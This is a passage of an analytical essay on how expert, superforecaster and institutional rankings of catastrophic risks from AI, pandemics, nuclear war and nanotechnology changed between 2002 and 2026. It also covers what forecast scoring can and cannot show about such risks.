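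| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 2% | No |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | No |

The survey's other forecast was a 98% chance that wars would kill at least a million people in total, and they almost certainly have. The wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine alone account for most or all of that million.

COVID-19 passed one million deaths within its first year. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether it spread to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory. If researchers had altered the virus, it would count towards the survey's 30% estimate for an engineered pandemic, not its 60% estimate for a natural one. A wild virus that escaped during an experiment would not clearly fit either category.

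Even the meaning of "pandemic" is uncertain here. HIV was already killing more than a million people a year in 2008, so on a literal reading of the question, the forecast for natural pandemics came true within months. The respondents were presumably thinking of new outbreaks, but the questionnaire did not specify this.

Even if COVID-19 counts as a natural pandemic, it can't show that 60% was the right number. On the same assumption of constant risk, a 2008 forecast of 30% implies about a 7% chance of such a pandemic by now, while 60% implies 17% and 90% implies 37%. A single event always gives the most support to the forecast that made it most likely, so the pandemic favors 60% over 30%, but it favors 90% over 60% about as strongly.

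Testing a 60% forecast properly would require many separate 60% forecasts, to see whether about six in ten came true, but the survey contains only one. COVID-19 also killed well under 1% of humanity, so it barely tests the survey's estimates for a billion deaths or for extinction, where the order of the risks was very different.

The disasters that have not happened are no more informative. If the other six medians in the table were exactly right and the risks were independent, there would be about a 77% chance that none of the six would have happened by now. Halving those probabilities would raise that chance to about 89%, so eighteen years without a nuclear war or an AI disaster are unsurprising in either case.

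### What four quiet years can show

The same problem is worse for the catastrophes at the centre of the newer rankings, because their probabilities are lower. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. If the risk is the same in each of the 78 years, those forecasts imply a yearly risk of 0.164% for the experts and 0.028% for the superforecasters.

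Four years have now passed without a catastrophe. The experts' forecast implied a 99.35% chance of that outcome, and the superforecasters' implied 99.89%. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of these probabilities shifts the odds between the two forecasts by about half a percent in the superforecasters' favour.

Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now favour the superforecasters' by 50.1% to 49.9%. Waiting longer does surprisingly little to show which forecast is right.

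| What happens | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Four quiet years | 0.5% towards the lower forecast |
| All 78 years are quiet | 11% towards the lower forecast |
| A catastrophe in any one year | About sixfold towards the higher forecast |

About 500 years without a catastrophe would double the odds in favour of the lower forecast. A single catastrophe would shift the odds much further towards the higher forecast, but too late to help anyone decide how to prevent it.

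In their actual forecasts, both the experts and the superforecasters expected the early years to be fairly safe, rather than assuming a constant risk. The experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.35%, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If 2030 arrives without one, the odds favoring the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' will fall by only about a third of a percent.

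A decade without a catastrophe can hardly test a ranking, because an analyst who puts nuclear war above AI and one who puts AI above nuclear war both expect that in most decades neither will kill a tenth of humanity. Useful evidence has to come from events that are reasonably likely and about which the two sides disagree. The AI benchmark results were events of this kind, so four of them could separate the groups far more than four years of survival could, although they measured only capability.

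### Forecasts over decades

Another way to judge forecasts for 2050 or 2100 is to check how accurate past forecasts were over similar spans. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found it hard to learn much from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without explaining what "reliable" meant. Others were precise but gave no probability, so a reader can't tell a confident forecast from a guess. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple rule, so we can't know whether they were difficult. Even the best-known exercises seem to have had no plan to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its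 results had many of the same weaknesses.

Bostrom's 2002 list, which gave no probabilities, and Rees's estimate that civilisation had even odds of surviving share some of these faults. The 2022 tournament avoided most of them, but its organisers could not shorten the wait to find out whether the forecasts were right.

Muehlhauser thought the most promising evidence was a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which would resolve in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

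The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts. Lower scores are better. The historical-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true share of countries or borders that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear proliferation | Changes to borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
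| Historical-rate rule | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No-change rule | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The proliferation experts did well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

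When the experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not just raising more alarms. This matters because people often suspect specialists of exaggerating the danger they study.

Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders, and their accuracy declined about two and a half times as fast with distance in time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains when a country will break up. If so, expertise should improve long-range forecasts most for the physical parts of a risk, such as how many countries could make a pathogen, and least for how governments or an unfamiliar kind of AI would behave.

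The study is encouraging but small. Only four proliferation experts took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10%, so most answers were exactly zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Several of the countries already had publicly known weapons programmes. Forecasters have nothing so visible to count for AI catastrophes and engineered pandemics.

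The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a far smaller event than the nuclear catastrophes in later surveys.

| Nuclear weapon used in combat | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| Within 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one, so the experts have the better scores so far. But those scores don't help with the second half of the century. The two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so trusting the experts would barely change the estimate for 2097.

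The experts' lead also depends on no one having used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the other forecasters' 0.73. The experts were less worried than the others, and less worried forecasters score better when no catastrophe happens. In the 2022 tournament the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, so years without a catastrophe will slightly favour the superforecasters.

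Years can also pass without a catastrophe even when the risk is high. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without one. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from one run of history whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

One recommendation is to score forecasts of catastrophe with a logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The second forecaster's penalty is twice as large, which gives forecasters a reason not to round small risks down to zero. The choice of rule makes no practical difference as long as no disaster happens.

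### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these among them:

- whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists
- American spending on computer research and development, and the share of the economy that comes from software and information services
- the share of adults in work or looking for it in rich countries
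- global temperature, the cost of hydrogen, and the share of electricity from wind and sunlight
- the number of declared international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people, for which both groups predicted about two
- whether anyone has used nuclear weapons and caused significant casualties

We will also be able to check the forecasts of global catastrophe and extinction by 2030, but we will learn almost nothing from them if neither happens, as nearly everyone expects.

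The question about Bostrom could do more to show which group is more accurate. The superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the odds in favour of the experts will rise ninefold, and if he does not, the odds in favour of the superforecasters will rise by about 9%. The answer would still be one philosopher's judgement about capability, and would not directly show whether such a system is dangerous.

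The organisers also plan to compare forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years with their beliefs about existential risk. If the most accurate forecasters in 2030 share a view of the long-run danger, that would be better evidence than the first 38 questions provided. It would still mean extrapolating from events eight years away to one that may be 50 or more years away, and Tetlock and colleagues found that how safely anyone can do this depends heavily on the subject.

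## Why the order changed between 2005 and 2026

The table sets out the main rankings with every other hazard removed.

| Year | Source | Who answered | What they ranked by | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom | One philosopher | Chance of extinction, no date | Nanotechnology, nuclear, AI, biological |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Conference participants | Chance of a million deaths by 2100 | Biological, nuclear, nanotechnology, AI |
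| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | The same participants | Chance of extinction by 2100 | AI and nanotechnology (tied), biological, nuclear |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Its own staff | Value of extra money | Biological, AI, nuclear, nanotechnology |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | The two authors, after workshops | Chance of permanent ruin within 100 years | AI (very uncertain), biological and nanotechnology (tied), nuclear |
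| 2020 | Ord | One philosopher | Chance of permanent ruin within 100 years | AI, biological, nuclear; nanotechnology not separate |
| 2022 | Forecasting tournament | Superforecasters | Chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | Nuclear, AI, biological |
| 2022 | Forecasting tournament | Superforecasters | Chance of extinction by 2100 | AI, nuclear, biological |
| 2022 | Forecasting tournament | Experts, each on their own field | Chance of extinction by 2100 | AI, biological, nuclear |
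| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | AI experts | Chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | AI about 67% of the total if AI progress is rapid, about 30% if it is slow; no separate figures for the rest |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Its own staff and advisers | Value of extra work | AI, biological, nuclear (within great power conflict) |
| 2026 | UK risk register | Government departments | Likelihood and harm to Britain within five years | Biological, nuclear; AI and nanotechnology absent |

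Five rows concern extinction or permanent ruin over roughly a century, so they can fairly be compared. Bostrom's 2002 list is also comparable if one ignores its missing date. The rankings in these five rows differ much less than those in the table as a whole. AI ranks first or ties for first in all five, and biological risk ranks above nuclear war in four.

That leaves three changes to explain. AI rose from third of the four in 2002 to joint first in 2008. Nanotechnology dropped out of the rankings, mainly because the technology stalled. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above disease, reversing the usual order.

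The 2022 superforecasters and the 2026 experts answered nearly the same question about the death of a tenth of humanity, but they were different kinds of people. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours ranked the value of extra effort, so their rankings can be compared only with each other. The British register can't be compared with any other ranking here because it uses a five-year horizon.

### Counting deaths or counting permanent loss

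The cleanest way to test whether the threshold changes the order is to compare the same people's answers at different thresholds in the same year. In 2008, the Oxford participants answered one questionnaire on which they put AI last of the four risks for a million deaths and joint first for extinction. In 2022, the superforecasters put nuclear war above AI for the death of a tenth of humanity and below it for extinction. A reader who switched from rankings by deaths to rankings by extinction would therefore see AI overtake nuclear war, even though nobody had changed their mind.

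Bostrom ranked risks differently over different time horizons. EarthSky quotes him placing nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemics high among near- to mid-term catastrophes, and describing advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as new risks that people might create. Over the longer term, he argued in *Existential Risk*, most of the biggest risks to humanity's whole future come from breakthroughs still ahead in biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

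But the threshold rose and then fell again. Rees and Posner wrote mostly about disasters short of extinction, the Oxford authors concentrated on extinction and permanent loss, and the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel went back to counting deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2026 panel's scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert still attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, which suggests that AI's lead did not depend entirely on the extinction threshold.

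Lower thresholds can also make AI seem to have become more dangerous. In a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, 18 were estimated to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and five stayed above 10% even with practical precautions (University of Queensland, 2026). The study's threshold for catastrophe was far lower than extinction, so its figures suggest a sharp rise when compared with the 2008 median of 5% for extinction by 2100.

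### Danger or neglectedness

The shift from ranking risks by danger to ranking them by neglectedness explains why AI entered the funders' lists, but it explains less well why AI stayed at the top. Open Philanthropy rated AI and biological risk as equally dangerous in early 2015, and it ranked nuclear weapons lower partly because other foundations already worked on them. The 2022 superforecasters also favoured spending extra money on AI, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely.

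Since then, AI safety has become less neglected and nuclear security more so. By 80,000 Hours' counts, the number of people working on AI safety has grown about tenfold since 2017. Nuclear security lost a funder that had supplied about 45% of its money. If nothing else had changed, an extra worker on AI would now achieve a tenth as much as before and an extra dollar on nuclear security nearly twice as much, so AI's advantage would have shrunk about eighteenfold.

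80,000 Hours still ranks AI first. AI was so far ahead in its 2017 scores that dividing AI's score by eighteen would not have changed the order, and the organisation has since come to see the problem as more urgent. So neglectedness helped AI get noticed, but AI's rank now depends mostly on beliefs about how much is at stake.

### COVID-19 and cheaper biotechnology

COVID-19 does not seem to have moved biological risk up the long-range order. Ord had already ranked engineered pandemics second in the text he finished before the pandemic began. Four years later he called the changes since then mixed and did not change his estimate. The superforecasters made their forecasts more than two years into the pandemic and ranked disease third, behind AI and nuclear war.

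The pandemic changed what people worried about, but in the World Economic Forum's surveys the effect did not last. Ord recalls that biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of overspending after the crisis, followed by neglect, but he thinks Britain and the United States moved to neglect without overspending first.

Biotechnology has become cheaper and faster, partly through AI. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has since predicted the structures of about 200 million. Ord does not think this adds directly to existential risk, but he expects faster progress in biology to leave less time to prepare for new dangers.

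The effect of cheaper biotechnology on the ranking is hard to see because AI also contributes to pandemic risk. Analysts who count AI-assisted pandemics under AI will record that effect as a rise in the risk from AI.

### The war in Ukraine and the end of arms control

In his book, Ord had called war between great powers in the 2020s "almost unthinkable". By 2024 he thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, though not as close as in the Cuban missile crisis. He expected arsenals to grow as the last treaty limiting them expired.

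The superforecasters started work about four months after the invasion, which might explain why they ranked nuclear war above disease. Nobody had asked them the same questions before the war, so its effect on their answers is unknown. Later evidence does not suggest a lasting rise. In 2024, another group of superforecasters gave a much smaller nuclear disaster a lower probability than the first group had given the larger one, and the British government lowered the likelihood of its nuclear scenario in 2026. Ord thought the risk had gone up, but not by enough to change his estimate.

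Competition over AI may now add to the nuclear danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways this could happen:

- Governments might automate more of their nuclear decision-making, leaving people less time to think in a crisis.
- Nobody can count an AI system's abilities as they would count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win a war.
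- A government that saw a rival's AI improving very rapidly might risk a war to avoid permanent inferiority.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure about the last of these, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed state. They also accept that AI could help monitor arms agreements. But if they are right that AI raises the risk of nuclear war overall, some of the risk that forecasters attribute to nuclear war depends on AI, and an AI arms race could raise both risks without changing their order.

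### AI progress

The strongest evidence that AI progress affects the ranking comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 survey, because the same experts gave forecasts for both slow and rapid progress. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, where AI might not rank first.

Experts have also come to expect more from AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares answers from people who took part in both the first and eighth waves of the same panel. The share of experts who thought AI would most probably be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership cannot explain the shift. However,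 the question was about AI's importance, not its danger.

Progress in AI cannot explain how AI came to rank first for extinction risk, because it was already joint first in 2008. It ranked first again in Ord's 2020 table, when the most impressive systems played games, and in the 2022 tournament, which closed before ChatGPT's release. Progress probably kept AI at the top while nanotechnology dropped in the rankings, and probably explains why AI still led when forecasters counted deaths as well as extinction.

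### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers offer a check from people who mostly do not specialise in catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey from October 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the largest such survey at the time. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

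Müller and Bostrom had already asked four groups nearly the same question in 2012 and 2013, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about less capable machines, which only had to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The table gives the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

| Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | – | 8% |
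| 2016 | Authors at leading AI conferences | 5% | – |
| 2019 | Authors at leading AI conferences | 2% | – |
| 2022 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | Authors at those two and four other venues | 5% | 9% |

There is no evidence here that the typical researcher became more pessimistic. The mean estimate fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out in between and the date by which researchers gave the machines an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The four extra venues do not explain the fall, because researchers who published in them held similar opinions to the rest.

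The answers may not show the full effect of faster progress, because the question was conditional on the machines existing and had no deadline. Expecting the machines sooner would therefore raise a person's answer only if they thought speed itself made a bad outcome more likely.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked roughly 650 of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median was again 5%, the same figure that participants at the 2008 conference gave for extinction by AI before 2100. The 2023 question covered more outcomes, so the researchers' median for extinction alone would presumably have been no higher.

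These figures show no clear rise in AI's probability. The two medians are equal, but they come from different groups, so they do not prove that nothing changed. People also favour round numbers, and many may write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

AI's standing clearly rose. The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority grew from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Researchers also came to see the problem of machines doing what people ask for, rather than what they want, as more important and harder to solve. Their biggest worries were more immediate than extinction, with 86% saying false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 73% saying the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

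So this group's estimate of the chance of disaster stayed about the same, while more people decided the risk was worth acting on. A 5% chance of extinction would have justified a great deal of work in 2008, but few people outside the conference took the number seriously. This check only covers the period up to 2023, before the most rapid advances. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it ran the survey again in 2024 but has not yet published the results.

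### Who answered

Estimates can change more with the choice of respondents than with a decade of events. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24%, three times the figure from the most-cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and 65% of the attendees replied, compared with 29% of the top authors.

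*Existential risk from AI survey results* shows the same pattern among people who work on AI risk. Their estimates were notably higher than those from the 2008 conference or from AI researchers in general.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%. The event, which lasted about an hour, raised the average estimate by six percentage points. The high estimates therefore had far more to do with who chose to attend than with what they heard, although they were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

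These differences concern the size of the risk. The effect on the order is smaller, as the 2022 tournament shows. For extinction from AI by 2100, the medians were:

- general existential-risk experts: 4.75%;
- AI experts: 3%;
- nuclear and biological experts: 2%;
- superforecasters: 0.38%.

The nuclear and biological experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, although they might have had a professional reason to rank AI low. Nuclear experts gave 0.55% for their own field, and biological experts gave 1.01% for theirs. AI therefore ranked first for extinction even without the answers of people who study it, but whether disease or nuclear war came second depended on who answered.

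### How independent are the rankings?

Every pre-2022 ranking of risks of extinction or permanent ruin in the table has an author who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Contributors to the 2015 report *12 Risks* also include Müller, who had just surveyed AI experts with Bostrom.

Agreement among people who share an office is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. If the errors in these four rankings had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the four together would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent rankings, by the standard formula 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8).

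Reference works can make the same opinion look more widely held. The encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* begins with nanotechnology and then nuclear war, as Bostrom's list does, and describes the same bacterium-sized robots that eat organic matter. The Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* reproduces the 2008 medians as the results of a survey of "experts", although Sandberg and Bostrom never reported their respondents' specialities.

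Funding links many of the later studies. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that formed in the early 2000s around effective altruism, concern for the distant future and existential risk. It attributes the spread of these ideas into the mainstream in 2022 partly to large funding from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours belongs to the same movement, and Open Philanthropy paid for the follow-up to the tournament.

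A suspicious reader could conclude that a small group decided early that AI was the greatest danger, paid for research into it, chose the questions and recruited many of the people who answered them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that the preoccupation of effective altruists with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

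AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in its survey. It wrote to about 20,000 authors individually, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and about 15% replied. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. The median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. This shows that activists did not produce the 5% figure, although it does not show that people who have barely considered a question can estimate its probability.

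On the more favourable reading, the Oxford group noticed a danger early and others later came to agree. The worry is much older than the group. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

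The best-known sign of wider agreement came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a par with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Kestin and Soares, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

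The statement names the three risks that had led the Oxford lists since nanotechnology dropped out. But it doesn't rank AI above the other two or give a probability, so someone who put the risk at 0.1% could have signed it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%. The arguments had also been in print for years, so the signatories did not reach their view in isolation. Their support is evidence that people who understood the technology found those arguments persuasive. That is stronger evidence than another list from Oxford, but weaker than an independent discovery would have been.

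Few of the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, so their forecasts are a better test of whether AI's high ranking was only a shared prejudice. If it were, they should have ranked AI low. They ranked it as the most likely cause of extinction, which supports the early judgement about the order. But they put the probability at only 0.38%, which does not support estimates such as Ord's 10%.

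Asking AI researchers to compare risks would be another good test, but Grace and colleagues asked them only about AI. A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, comes closest to a comparison. In that survey, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.
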